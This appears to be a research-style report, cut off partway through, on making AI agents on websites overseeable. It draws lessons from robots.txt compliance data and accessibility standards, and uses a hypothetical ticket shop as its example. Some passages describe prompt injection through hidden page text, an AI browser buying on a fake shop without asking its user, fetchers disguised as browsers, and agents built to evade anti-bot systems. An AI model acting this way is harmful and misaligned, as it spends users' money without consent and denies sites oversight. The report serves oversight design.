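# Permissions, consent, rate limits and audit trails for AI agents on websites: lessons from robots.txt and web accessibility

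## How crawlers, screen readers and agents use a website

On the web, an AI agent is an AI system that acts on websites to carry out a task a person has given it. If someone types "two seats for Saturday, under £80", the agent searches, compares options, fills in the form and may pay. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, characterises agents by how little supervision they need, how complex a goal they can pursue, whether they act directly on their surroundings and how well they handle vague instructions.

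Developers built most websites for people looking at a screen, and agents have to use the same pages. Some sites have begun to add an agent interface, meaning any part of a website made for agents to read or act through. Designers of these interfaces can learn from two precedents. In the 1990s, webmasters adopted robots.txt, a text file of requests, to deal with crawlers, the programs that search engines use to fetch pages in bulk. Accessibility standards arose because disabled people who use assistive software, such as screen readers, needed pages whose code describes their content correctly. An agent can be as fast as a crawler and often reads a page the way a screen reader does, but it can also spend its user's money when the user isn't watching.

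### Browsers, crawlers and robots.txt

When a person opens a page, the browser sends the site's server a request, a short message containing a method (GET to fetch something, POST to submit a form), the page's path and headers with further details. The server returns a status code and, if the request succeeds, the page's HTML. *Overview of HTTP*, from MDN's reference site for web developers, explains that the browser then reads the HTML and requests the scripts, images and layout instructions it needs to assemble the page. HTTP does not retain information between requests, so to remember a customer's basket, a shop has the browser store a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each later request to link it to the same session.

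None of this reveals much about who sent a request. The user-agent header contains the name a program gives for itself, and a program can send any name. The cookie ties a request to a logged-in customer's session, but it is the same whether the customer or an agent in the customer's browser clicks.

A crawler sends the same kind of request for a different reason. It fetches some pages, follows their links to others and carries on to its operator's schedule, with nobody waiting for any particular page. The server bears the load. *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a set of slides from a standards workshop, traces robots.txt to 1994, when crawlers were overwhelming the site of a webmaster, Martijn Koster. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, later wrote the formal version, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards,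 published in 2022. A theatre ticket shop might put this file at the root of its site:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
Disallow: /account/
Allow: /account/help/
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

The first four lines apply to every crawler that the file doesn't name. These crawlers should stay out of the checkout and account pages, but they may visit the help pages because the longest matching path takes precedence. The last two lines are a request for ExampleBot to stay off the whole site. Every other crawler may visit any path the file doesn't list, such as /events/.

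Robots.txt depends on the crawler to look for its own name and comply with the rules. Koster and colleagues describe these as rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and say they "are not a form of access authorization". Listing a path also reveals it to anyone who reads the file. A rule can only name a crawler and allow or disallow a path, so a site cannot write "hold at most four seats" or "ask the customer before buying".

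It isn't obvious that an agent should read robots.txt at all. Google distinguishes its crawlers from its fetchers, which typically make a single request on behalf of a user. It states that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt because a person has just asked for the page. Google's list of these fetchers includes Google-Agent, the name under which agents on its infrastructure browse and act for users. The argument has some merit, since a browser doesn't consult robots.txt either and isn't expected to. But it is easiest to accept when one person is waiting for one page. An agent comparing every performance in a season may open hundreds of pages on a single instruction, which looks like a crawl to the server.

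### Screen readers and the accessibility tree

A screen reader turns a page into speech or braille for people who can't see it. The browser converts the HTML into a tree of all its elements, the DOM (document object model), and then derives from it a second, usually smaller tree for assistive software, called the accessibility tree. The screen reader works from this second tree rather than from the picture on the screen. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, an element in this tree has a name, a description, a role and a state. The Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree* gives the example of a button with the role "button", the name "Post Comment" and the state "focusable".

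Assistive technologies also send users' commands back to the browser. The New Zealand Government's *Browsers, code and assistive technologies* describes how, when a user says "Click Submit application", speech recognition software has the browser press the element named "Submit application". The name therefore lets the software find the element as well as telling users what it does, and an agent that reads the accessibility tree depends on it in the same way.

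Here is one labelled field from the ticket shop's account page:

```
<label for="new-email">New email address</label>
<input type="email" id="new-email" required>
```

Software can tell from these two lines that there is a required text box named "New email address" that expects an email address. To link the name to the box, the label's "for" attribute must exactly match the field's "id", according to *Labeling Controls*, a tutorial from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body. If a developer mistypes either one, the page looks the same to a sighted customer, but a screen reader "cannot tell the user what data needs to be entered", as the University of Melbourne's *Form Labels* puts it.

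Where HTML has no suitable element, developers can add ARIA attributes, which describe an element's role, name or state to assistive software. The attributes only describe the element, so if a developer gives the name "Search" to a button that places an order, the browser will still pass that name to a screen reader.

### How an agent reads and acts

*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the basic cycle of a browser agent, which observes the page, acts, and observes again. Agents differ in what they observe and how they act.

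Some agents work from screenshots. A vision model finds the button in the picture, and the agent clicks at those coordinates. Such an agent sees roughly what a person sees, including purely visual cues. *Build agent-friendly websites*, a Google guide for developers by Kulikowski and More, points out that an agent will probably treat a big Delete button with more caution than a small Help link. The guide also calls the method slow and expensive. The agent may have to scroll to find a button further down the page. A typo in the code that links a label to its box doesn't affect the agent, because the words still appear beside the box.

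Other agents read the page's structure, either the HTML or the accessibility tree. *TimeWarp* (2026) prints one wiki page in all these forms, and in the tree version each link is a short numbered line with its role, its name and the word "clickable". The agent answers with a link's number, and the code around the model clicks it. This format is compact and includes parts of the page that aren't on the screen. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, note that agents that parse HTML can also read text hidden from human visitors. A user watching the screen may therefore not know what the agent has read.

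Sources disagree about which method dominates. Chrome for Developers' *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* (2026) calls the accessibility tree agents' "primary data model", whereas Kang and colleagues class the computer-use agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as mainly vision-based. Most current agents probably mix the two, as Kulikowski and More report. A poor tree therefore hinders some agents badly and others only a little. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) adds that developers have filled in the tree on phones poorly for as long as anyone has measured it, so agents that use it get incomplete information.

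All these views were designed for users other than agents, and *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) argues that it is dangerous for agents to rely on them. A browser keeps track of where each element comes from and what it can do. Converting the page into text or an image discards this information, so an advertisement and the site's own checkout button look alike to the model. This makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it in order to make the agent act against its user's wishes.

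The remaining method is to give the agent tools. A tool is a named function with described inputs that an agent can call directly. For example, the agent can ask for four seats at a given performance and get a structured answer without having to find the right buttons on the page. A website can offer tools through WebMCP, a proposed browser interface that lets a web page register them. *WebMCP* is a draft from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, not a W3C standard.

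### Whom each convention binds

The IETF publishes the format of robots.txt, and each site writes its own file. The company that operates a crawler is responsible for following the file. If the company ignores it, the site pays for the extra traffic and loses its say over which pages others copy.

With accessibility, the duty falls on the site instead of the visitor. W3C publishes ARIA and the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a set of testable criteria for pages that disabled people can use, and the site has to meet them. When it falls short, a blind customer can't buy a ticket, and the seller may never find out why.

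Robots.txt depends on the visitor to comply, while accessibility depends on the site. In both cases, the party that has to make the effort is not the one that suffers when nobody makes it, so voluntary compliance is unreliable.

An agent interface needs duties for both the website and the agent. If the ticket shop describes a tool as "check availability" when it actually reserves seats, even a perfectly obedient agent will block seats by accident. An accurate description doesn't help if the agent repeats the call all night. In both cases, much of the harm falls on other customers, who find the show full.

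The AI Agent Index found that standards for how agents should behave on the web are unsettled. Companies argue that their agents act for users, while sites can neither verify nor control the agents' access. In W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the review of WebMCP by W3C's Technical Architecture Group, one member observed in September 2026 that the proposal still had no permission layer. The group is also worried that developers have started putting text for agents into ARIA attributes. Another member objected that assistive technology "is for people". Screen reader users would have to listen to the instructions meant for agents.

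### The ticket shop and its four tools

A hypothetical shop sells tickets for a theatre with 1,000 seats. Its servers handle 50 requests a second, and it offers agents four tools.

The first, search_events, only reads data. Its main danger is volume, since a single agent sending 50 searches a second would use up the servers' capacity. The results can also endanger agents if promoters write their own event descriptions, because a promoter can hide instructions in them.

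An agent can use hold_seats to reserve up to four seats per call for ten minutes without paying. It can reserve the entire hall with 250 calls, which the servers can process in five seconds, and every other customer then sees a sold-out show. Keeping the seats reserved takes another 250 calls every ten minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is less than 1 per cent of what the servers can handle, so an alarm on server load would not go off.

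The third tool, buy_tickets, spends money. An agent can pick the matinee instead of the evening show, pay twice after a slow response, or buy from the wrong seller. Iqbal recounts a test in which researchers told Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to order an Apple Watch on a site that imitated Walmart's. Some of the time, Comet entered the user's stored payment details and address and placed the order within seconds, without checking with the user first.

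The last, change_email, may be the worst, though it looks the most harmless. If the shop sends tickets and password resets to the address on the account, whoever controls the new address controls the account. The warning about the change may also go to the thief, unless the shop writes to the old address too.

### What "overseeable" means

An agent interface is overseeable if the people responsible can see what an agent does, limit it, stop it and later reconstruct what happened. Four parties need these abilities, each in a different form.

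| Party | See | Limit | Stop | Reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | What the agent is about to do in their name | Spending, and which tools it may call | The task under way, and all further access | Which purchases the agent made, and on what instruction |
| Site | Which requests come from an agent, and on whose authority | Calls and held seats per agent and per account | One agent, without shutting out its user or other agents | The calls behind a disputed order |
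| Agent's provider | What its agent reads and does on each site | What the agent may do without approval | One task, or every copy of a faulty version | Which input led to which action |
| Outside authority | The rules that site and provider claim to follow | What those rules may permit | A practice, by acting against the site or the provider | Who controlled each step, and when someone could have intervened |

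"Provider" here means the company that runs the agent for the user. The provider often builds the agent on another company's model, and the AI Agent Index concludes that no single entity is clearly responsible in such arrangements.

Being able to see what an agent is doing and stop it helps a user little if the chance comes at the wrong moment or at the wrong level of detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks only after an irreversible step has merely notified its user. A user who approves a general plan also can't catch an error in its details. For example, "buy two tickets for Saturday" sounds right to someone who wants the evening show, even if the agent is about to book the matinee. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore lists specific mechanisms that designers have to build, including a preview of the plan, confirmation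 of risky steps and a way to interrupt or take over.

Reconstructing an agent's actions also helps hold an organization accountable for them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes oversight, which can stop an action, from governance, which makes an organization answer for it. An outside authority needs more than logs for governance. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), the records must show who controlled a given part of the workflow, what evidence was available and when intervention was possible.

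The four parties' interests clash most clearly over comparison. Suppose the ticket shop adds a booking fee and the theatre's own box office doesn't. A customer's agent can check both in moments. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) observes that such an agent can see across platforms in a way that no single platform can, and *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) says that it extends competition beyond a platform's own range. Some sites earn more when customers pay more, such as the shopping sites in *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) that charge sellers a percentage of the price. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) warns that AI shoppers may make platforms' usual ways of earning money ineffective. So the shop has a financial motive to block the agent. It also has a respectable reason, because comparison agents do add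 load to its servers, and an outsider can't tell from the block which reason is behind it.

A shop that lets an agent in can still try to steer it towards more expensive products. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests for this by keeping the user's decision the same, varying the site's incentives and checking whether the agent still buys the best product for the user.

An agent that announces itself is easy to block, so its provider has a reason not to identify it. The AI Agent Index reports that some agents are explicitly designed to get past anti-bot systems. The user may want to hold the shop accountable without telling it very much. A record complete enough to settle a dispute over one ticket could also reveal every show the customer looked at, the price at which they gave up, and who the second seat was for.

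## How far crawlers have obeyed robots.txt

Robots.txt provides thirty years of evidence on whether operators of automated software follow published rules that nobody enforces. The big search engines had good commercial reasons to comply, but AI companies have weaker ones, and their record is mixed.

### From a mailing list to an internet standard

The convention's original text, The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), lists another problem besides overloaded servers. Crawlers were following links to scripts with side effects, such as voting, so a program built only to read pages could cast a vote by accident. Similarly, a crawler that followed a "hold these seats" link on the ticket shop's site would hold seats by accident.

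Koster first named his file RobotsNotWanted.txt, according to *Robots.txt*, a history of the convention, and the members of a mailing list then agreed on a syntax and the shorter name. In July 1994, Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE* that most robots in operation either used the file already or had promised support. Two years later, Koster (1996) explained in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion* that the design ruled out special network protocols and any changes to clients or servers. The file was therefore easy to adopt, since anyone who ran a server could add one. But it also meant that nothing in the web's protocols, clients or servers could make a crawler comply, and the 1994 text describes the convention as "not enforced by anybody".

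The convention stayed informal for 25 years. Google set out to make it a standard partly because developers had interpreted the rules somewhat differently over the years, according to its *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). RFC 9309 settled many of these differences in 2022. If a server answers a request for robots.txt with "not found", the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the server answers with an internal error, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. Crawlers also shouldn't use a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours.

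The 24-hour rule makes robots.txt a poor way to stop a crawler quickly. If a faulty crawler started tying up the ticket shop's seats at noon and the shop immediately added a line banning it, the crawler could carry on until noon the next day without breaking the standard. That is long enough to renew a ten-minute hold 144 times.

The wording on obedience softened as the standard neared publication. In a June draft, the IETF (2022) wrote that crawlers "are expected to obey" the rules, whereas the final version only requests that they do. The standard also states that a crawler "MUST" follow the rules it has downloaded, but in IETF documents that word defines what counts as conforming, and conforming is voluntary. Koster and colleagues warn that the protocol is "not a substitute for valid content security measures" and advise sites that want to control access to use a mechanism such as HTTP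 authentication. Under the standard, a crawler that opens a disallowed page has therefore ignored a request, though a court might see it differently.

### What search engines got in return

Search engines copied a site's pages and sent it visitors in return. *The text file that runs the internet* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes a Verge article that says robots.txt rested on this exchange. An engine that ignored robots.txt risked being blocked, which would leave pages missing from its index, and a site that blocked a major engine lost the visitors it sent.

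TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers and sells a bot paywall, has measured how many human visitors sites get in return for being crawled. Every 100 visits by Google's crawler to a group of TollBit's partner sites led to 454 human visits in the second quarter of 2024 and 312 a year later, according to its *State of the Bots* (2025). AI companies send far fewer visitors. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*, which covers TollBit's data for the first half of 2026, gives a figure of one human visit for every 179 AI bot visits to European publishers. A site that blocks such a bot loses few visitors, and the bot's operator knows that the site has little reason to let it back in.

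Operators still have some reason to obey robots.txt. Common Crawl, which publishes a web archive that many AI developers train on, argued in 2026 that a crawler needs to be distinguishable from badly behaved ones because site owners are losing patience with automated traffic. It expects site owners to increasingly block crawlers that don't identify themselves or don't honour robots.txt. But this gives operators a reason to comply only if they want sites to recognise their crawlers, which excludes those that disguise a scraper as a browser by sending Chrome's user-agent string.

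### Rules for AI crawlers

OpenAI announced its training crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023, and many sites responded by naming it in robots.txt. Estimates of how many did so vary widely, mostly because researchers look at different sites. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a study from UC San Diego and the University of Chicago, tracked 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. After a surge in bans in late 2023, 12 to 14 per cent of the very largest sites banned at least one AI crawler outright, compared with 8 to 10 per cent of the others.

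Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that the share of reputable sites blocking AI crawlers rose from 23 per cent in September 2023 to nearly 60 per cent in May 2025. In mid-2025, 52.5 per cent of TollBit's partner sites in the United States disallowed GPTBot, compared with 13.5 per cent of those in Asia and the Pacific. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found rules for GPTBot, including ones that allow it, on almost 21 per cent of the top 1,000 sites.

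Two more recent counts come from companies that sell web-scraping software. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) examined 11,100 landing pages and found that 12.7 per cent of sites ban at least one AI crawler by name. Thunderbit (2026) looked at the 10,000 most popular sites in May 2026 and found that 17.0 per cent had AI-specific bans.

Andrews gives a much higher figure in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, but it is probably wrong. He bases it on Zyte's survey and reaches four in ten only by adding the 27.2 per cent of sites that supposedly ban every crawler. Another Zyte chart puts blanket bans at 1.4 per cent, and Liu and colleagues found them on fewer than 2 per cent of the sites they followed.

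Liu and colleagues counted 484 sites that removed restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many were owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, and for these publishers the restrictions seem to have served partly as a bargaining position. Another 79 sites explicitly invited GPTBot. Some were shops that may have hoped for more customers, and some were misinformation sites whose owners may have wanted to influence what models learn.

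A site that bans crawlers can also lose human visitors. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School found that news publishers lost roughly 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers through robots.txt. The decline appeared in data on people's browsing, so it wasn't just a drop in bot visits.

A site may lack a rule against AI crawlers even though its owner doesn't want them. When Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, 75 per cent of those artists said they would probably use it. But many artists can't edit the file, because most of the 1,182 artists' websites the researchers examined were on hosting services that don't let customers do so. Squarespace, the most common host, offers a simple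 switch for disallowing AI crawlers, but only 17 per cent of the artists there had turned it on.

Companies that supply default robots.txt files have a great deal of influence. Thunderbit found a ready-made robots.txt from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, on 4.5 per cent of the top 10,000 sites. Thunderbit estimates that if Cloudflare switched this file on for new accounts, the global block rate would rise by five to eight percentage points without any publisher making a decision. If agent permissions also come to depend on defaults, an outside authority checking what site owners have agreed to will have to look at their hosts' settings too.

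### An experiment with four files

In 2025, researchers at Duke University published a large study of how bots respond to changes in a site's robots.txt. They analysed 40 days of traffic from 36 websites and identified 130 bots by their self-declared names. On one site, they also tested four versions of the file. The first was a permissive baseline, the second specified a 30-second delay between visits, the third allowed access to a single path, and the fourth banned bots from the whole site.

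For each of the stricter files, the researchers calculated a compliance ratio between 0 and 1.

| File | What the ratio measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 30-second delay | Share of requests at least 30 seconds after the same client's previous one | 0.618 |
| One permitted path | Share of requests that went to that path | 0.314 |
| Total ban | Share of requests that went to robots.txt itself, which crawlers may always fetch | 0.261 |

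During the total ban, a bot that opened robots.txt once and then fetched three other pages would score 0.25, which is close to the average. So about three-quarters of a typical bot's requests went to pages the site had disallowed.

The researchers concluded that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. That makes sense, since an operator that slows its bot down can still collect pages that a ban would put off limits. But the compliance score of 0.618 for the crawl delay is partly due to bots that visit infrequently anyway. Many already left 30 seconds between requests under the baseline file, which set no delay. A bot that visited only once also counted as compliant, because it had no second request that could come too soon. The drop from 0.618 to 0.314 therefore exaggerates the effect of a stricter rule. The low scores for the path rule and the total ban are more informative, because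 a bot is much less likely to avoid almost an entire site by chance.

It is also debatable whether ignoring a requested crawl delay is a breach. RFC 9309 does not define a way to request one, so a crawler can follow the standard fully and still request a page every second.

Bots that check sites' rankings for search engine optimisation complied with robots.txt the most, while search engine crawlers were among the least compliant. This is surprising because search engines stand to gain from complying. It may be because the category includes many minor crawlers, while the bargain with site owners mostly concerned a few large engines. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that a search engine's bot will comply.

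Some bots never fetched robots.txt, and AI search crawlers rarely did. Changing the file has no effect on a bot that doesn't read it. A missing request doesn't quite prove that a bot ignores the file, because its operator could fetch the file with one program and share the copy with its other programs. A site can't check this from its own logs.

Spoofing can make measured compliance too low or too high. A scraper that calls itself GPTBot makes OpenAI look less compliant when it misbehaves, while one that calls itself Chrome isn't counted among the 130 bots. The researchers could look for impostors by checking whether requests under one bot's name came from an unexpected network. They couldn't measure an operator's compliance from traffic that didn't identify it, and the scrapers that hide are probably the least inclined to obey. A site needs signed requests to identify senders more reliably.

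### Bots whose operators promised to comply

Liu and colleagues reached a more favourable result with a different method. They set up two small websites, one whose robots.txt banned every crawler and one that banned AI crawlers by name, and logged visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited uninvited. Seven of them obeyed, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Apple and Meta. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file and then ignored it. The ninth, ChatGPT-User, which opens pages for ChatGPT's users, visited once without fetching the file.

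The researchers also compared this behaviour with the operators' documentation. Nearly every crawler whose operator had promised to obey robots.txt did so when tested. They found no such promise from ByteDance.

In November 2024 they then asked AI assistants to open the two sites. The built-in fetchers of ChatGPT and Meta's assistant checked robots.txt and stayed away. But some of the thousands of third-party apps inside ChatGPT used their own software to fetch pages. The researchers identified 23 such fetchers, and only one obeyed the file properly. Another had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly, a third usually didn't fetch it, and the remaining 20 never did. Users of these apps would have had little reason to suspect that OpenAI's promise no longer applied.

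This helps to reconcile the two studies. The Duke team averaged over every bot that identified itself by name, whereas most visitors to Liu and colleagues' sites were crawlers from large companies that had published a policy. In 2024 and early 2025, a large company's published promise was good evidence that its crawler would comply. Sites had much less evidence about whether other crawlers would.

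Site owners cannot tell from their logs whether Google and Apple honour opt-outs from AI training. A site opts out by disallowing the names Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended in robots.txt, but no crawler visits under either name. The companies' ordinary search crawlers still fetch the pages, and the rule is meant to govern how the companies use the text afterwards.

### The evidence from 2026

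TollBit's figures suggest that compliance has become much worse. The company reported that 3.3 per cent of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. By the last quarter of 2025, the share was 30 per cent overall and 42 per cent for ChatGPT-User, according to Digiday.

TollBit has an interest in these numbers because it earns money when publishers decide that robots.txt isn't enough. The share can also rise without any bot changing its behaviour. If a bot makes the same 100 requests every month and more of the sites it visits add a ban, more of those requests count as bypasses. Sites were adding bans during this period, which probably explains some of the increase, but a ninefold rise in a year seems too large for that to explain all of it.

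TollBit found that about 15 per cent of identified AI page fetchers reached URLs that European sites had disallowed in the first half of 2026, as reported in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each opened disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them. Newer fetchers did better, but PPC Land points out that a bot can only break a rule if a site has written one. Only 9 per cent of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26 per cent in North America.

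TollBit also found that bots ignored the median European site's rules nearly three times as often as those of North American sites. This is doubtful evidence about Europe, because only 456 of the 3,906 publishers in the sample are European, and Digiday quotes a researcher who suggests that TollBit's mix of customers may explain the findings. Cloudflare and the security company DataDome don't see the same regional gap in bot traffic, although their data measure the amount of scraping, not obedience to robots.txt. TollBit's own results have also changed sharply. In mid-2025 it reported that European sites received 27 per cent fewer AI requests than American ones, and a year later it reported that the median European site received four times as many as the median North American site.

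Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?*, a small experiment, avoids some of these problems because the testers controlled both the pages and the requests. They gave each of 12 AI assistants two secret web addresses, one that robots.txt allowed and one that it disallowed. No other page linked to these addresses, so any visit had to come from the assistant. The testers pasted the addresses into the chat by hand, asked for a summary of each page and the unique reference number on it, and then checked the server's logs.

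ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not open the disallowed page, while the other nine did. Of those nine, Mistral's fetcher gave its real name, but several others were disguised. DeepSeek labelled its requests as Firefox, and Microsoft Copilot's came through an outside scraping company, labelled as Chrome. A single question to Grok produced visits from 17 internet addresses in several countries, each labelled as a browser on a Mac. A site that searched its logs for the names of AI bots would have missed the visits from DeepSeek, Copilot and Grok.

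This was one round of tests on one small site, so "3 of 12" isn't a reliable general estimate. The result also conflicts with TollBit's data on ChatGPT-User. ChatGPT may treat links that users paste differently from pages it chooses itself, or some of the traffic TollBit attributes to ChatGPT-User may come from impostors. OpenAI may also have changed the fetcher's behaviour between the two measurements. A further problem is that a site owner can't tell which of these explanations is true.

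### When a person has asked for the page

In Search Engine World's test, a person had pasted a link and asked for that page. Operators disagree most about whether robots.txt applies in this situation. Google exempts its user-triggered fetchers from robots.txt and added Google-Agent to them in March 2026. According to PPC Land, OpenAI removed its commitment to robots.txt for ChatGPT-User from its documentation in December 2025. OpenAI now states that the rules may not apply because a user initiated the visit. Perplexity takes a similar view. Anthropic stated in February 2026 that all three of its bots respect the file, including the one that fetches pages for users.

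| Operator | Stated policy for fetches that a user requests | Result in Search Engine World's test |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Generally ignores robots.txt | Gemini opened the disallowed page |
| OpenAI | Robots.txt may not apply | ChatGPT stayed away |
| Perplexity | Generally ignores robots.txt | Perplexity stayed away |
| Anthropic | Respects robots.txt | Claude stayed away |

OpenAI and Perplexity thus behaved better in this test than they promise to. The site cannot rely on this, since either company could change its behavior without breaking a promise.

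One argument for exempting user-triggered fetchers is that robots.txt was meant for robots, which the Web Robots Pages defined in 1994 as programs that move through the web by repeatedly following links. A program that opens one page on request doesn't do that, and the user could have opened the same page in a browser and pasted the text into the chat. For some people, the software is also the only practical way to read the page. Google's user-triggered fetchers include its Read Aloud service, which turns web pages into speech. If robots.txt bound all such fetchers, a site could shut out people who need pages read to them, perhaps without realising it. A shop could also ban price-comparison agents with one line, without giving a reason.

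Site owners can reply that the category of user-triggered fetchers is far too broad. Google's list includes both Google-Agent and a fetcher that makes link previews for text messages. An argument about link previews doesn't obviously apply to what an agent may do in a checkout. RFC 9309 is also less helpful to the operators than the 1994 text, because it describes crawlers as "automated clients" and mentions search engines only as an example. Liu and colleagues think the standard doesn't clearly cover user-triggered fetching.

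Site owners also have a practical objection, because they have to take the operator's word that a person requested the visit. ChatGPT-User made its unexplained visit to Liu and colleagues' test site when the researchers hadn't asked ChatGPT to open anything. They also observed that Meta used the same crawler names for collecting training data and for answering users, so a site couldn't allow one and refuse the other. If any operator can escape the rules by calling its traffic user-triggered, the operators that still obey are at a disadvantage.

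The exemption is reasonable for a program that reads a page aloud to the person who opened it, but less so as the software makes more requests per instruction. It also doesn't justify disguise. A fetcher that pretends to be Firefox deprives the site of the chance to refuse, and an operator that believes it is entitled to fetch a page for its user can do so under its own name, as Mistral did.

The ticket shop's robots.txt disallows /checkout/ to keep crawlers out of its order pages. A customer's agent that obeys this line can't buy the tickets the customer wants. But if agents ignore it, the shop loses its only published means of objecting to them, including those that hold seats all day and never pay.

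### AIPREF and the problem of defining AI use

In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences, or AIPREF, to give publishers a better vocabulary for expressing how AI systems should use their content. The vocabulary does not cover actions on a site. The group was due to deliver its specifications by September. In June it reported that it was nearly finished, and in September it issued a last call, the final round of comments before a group approves a document.

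Several participants then raised objections so basic that the group had to reconsider its approach. A central one, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), was that AI is a technique, not a purpose. Refusing "AI use" is somewhat like refusing the use of a particular programming language. Search engines use AI throughout their systems, even when they return an ordinary list of links, and other software uses it to translate pages or make them accessible. A publisher who only wanted to keep articles out of training data might therefore have refused these uses too, depending on how a company read the preference.

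After a meeting in Zürich, the editors proposed three categories based on how content is used. The first covers training or fine-tuning a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model that chatbots run on. The second covers using content in an AI system to generate output for its users. The third, provisionally called "search", permits such output only if it links to the source and contains verbatim excerpts instead of summaries. A newspaper could then refuse training and AI summaries but still appear in search results.

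Under the second category, a publisher could object to an AI-generated summary whether a crawler had collected the page months earlier or a user-triggered fetcher had just retrieved it. Nobody would have to establish who triggered the visit. But compliance would be even harder to check than with robots.txt, because a site's logs show who requested a page but not what the recipient did with it.

At the end of October 2025 the proposal still had no consensus. The group acknowledged that the draft had known problems and that few people had reviewed it, and it asked publishers and AI companies for comments before its meeting in Montreal. If everyone agreed on the three categories, the ticket shop could use them to keep its event descriptions out of a training set, but it still couldn't use them to limit an agent to four seats.

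## How far websites have followed accessibility standards, and why

Many countries have written accessibility standards into law, whereas robots.txt remains a request. Yet about 96 per cent of the most popular home pages contain accessibility errors that a program can detect. The laws seem to have improved websites, but much less than their wording suggests, and their effect depends heavily on whether anyone checks compliance.

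### How WCAG is built

WCAG has four principles, which *The Accessibility Capability Boundary* (2026) lists as perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. "Robust" means browsers and assistive technologies can interpret the content reliably. W3C divides the principles into 13 guidelines, and the guidelines into success criteria that a tester can mark as met or not met on a given page.

Criterion 1.4.3, for example, is the third criterion under the fourth guideline of the first principle. It requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. Criterion 4.1.2 requires that software can determine the name and role of every control. The ticket shop's email box fails this criterion if the code doesn't give the box a name.

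Each criterion has a level, from A (the least strict) through AA to AAA. At AAA, the contrast ratio rises to 7 to 1. A page that claims level AA has to meet every criterion at A and AA, so one unlabelled box is enough to fail it. The current version has 55 criteria at these two levels, according to the UK Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024). If a task takes several pages, all of them have to conform, so the shop can't claim conformance for its checkout while the payment page has a fault.

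W3C published the first version of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) in 1999 and the second in 2008. Göbbels, van Wessel and de Vries explain in *Access Denied* that the first mostly prescribed how to build a page, while the second described the result a page should achieve. Developers could now choose their own methods, but critics complained that smaller companies found the new version harder to interpret. WCAG 2.1 added 17 criteria in 2018, partly for phones, and WCAG 2.2 followed in 2023.

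W3C can't compel anyone to follow WCAG. Lawmakers gave it legal force by citing it, usually at level AA. The European Union did so for public bodies' websites from 2018 and for their apps from 2021. In 2024 the US Justice Department adopted WCAG 2.1 AA for state and local government.

A law that cites a technical standard needs a fixed text, but the standard keeps changing. The American rule adopts the June 2018 version of WCAG 2.1. That page now carries a banner marking it as outdated, and it links to explanatory pages that W3C can edit at any time. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) cites these links as a reason for delay, on the ground that public bodies can't tell what the rule requires. This seems overstated, since the rule adopts only the 2018 text and the explanatory pages are advice. But anyone who writes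 rules for agent interfaces will face the same choice between a fixed version that becomes outdated and one that changes while people are trying to comply with it.

### The WebAIM Million

The best-known measure of compliance comes from WebAIM, a non-profit at Utah State University. In February 2019 it ran its testing tool, WAVE, on the home pages of the top million websites (WebAIM, 2019), and it has repeated the test every year since. WAVE loads each page, runs its scripts and inspects the resulting DOM. It counts a fault as an error only if the fault notably affects users and very likely breaches WCAG at level A or AA.

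In 2019, 97.8 per cent of home pages had at least one such failure. The rate fell slowly to 94.8 per cent in 2025, then rose to 95.9 per cent in 2026 (Ott, 2026, *This, Still Not for Everyone*). The average page had 56.1 errors in 2026, up from 51 a year before.

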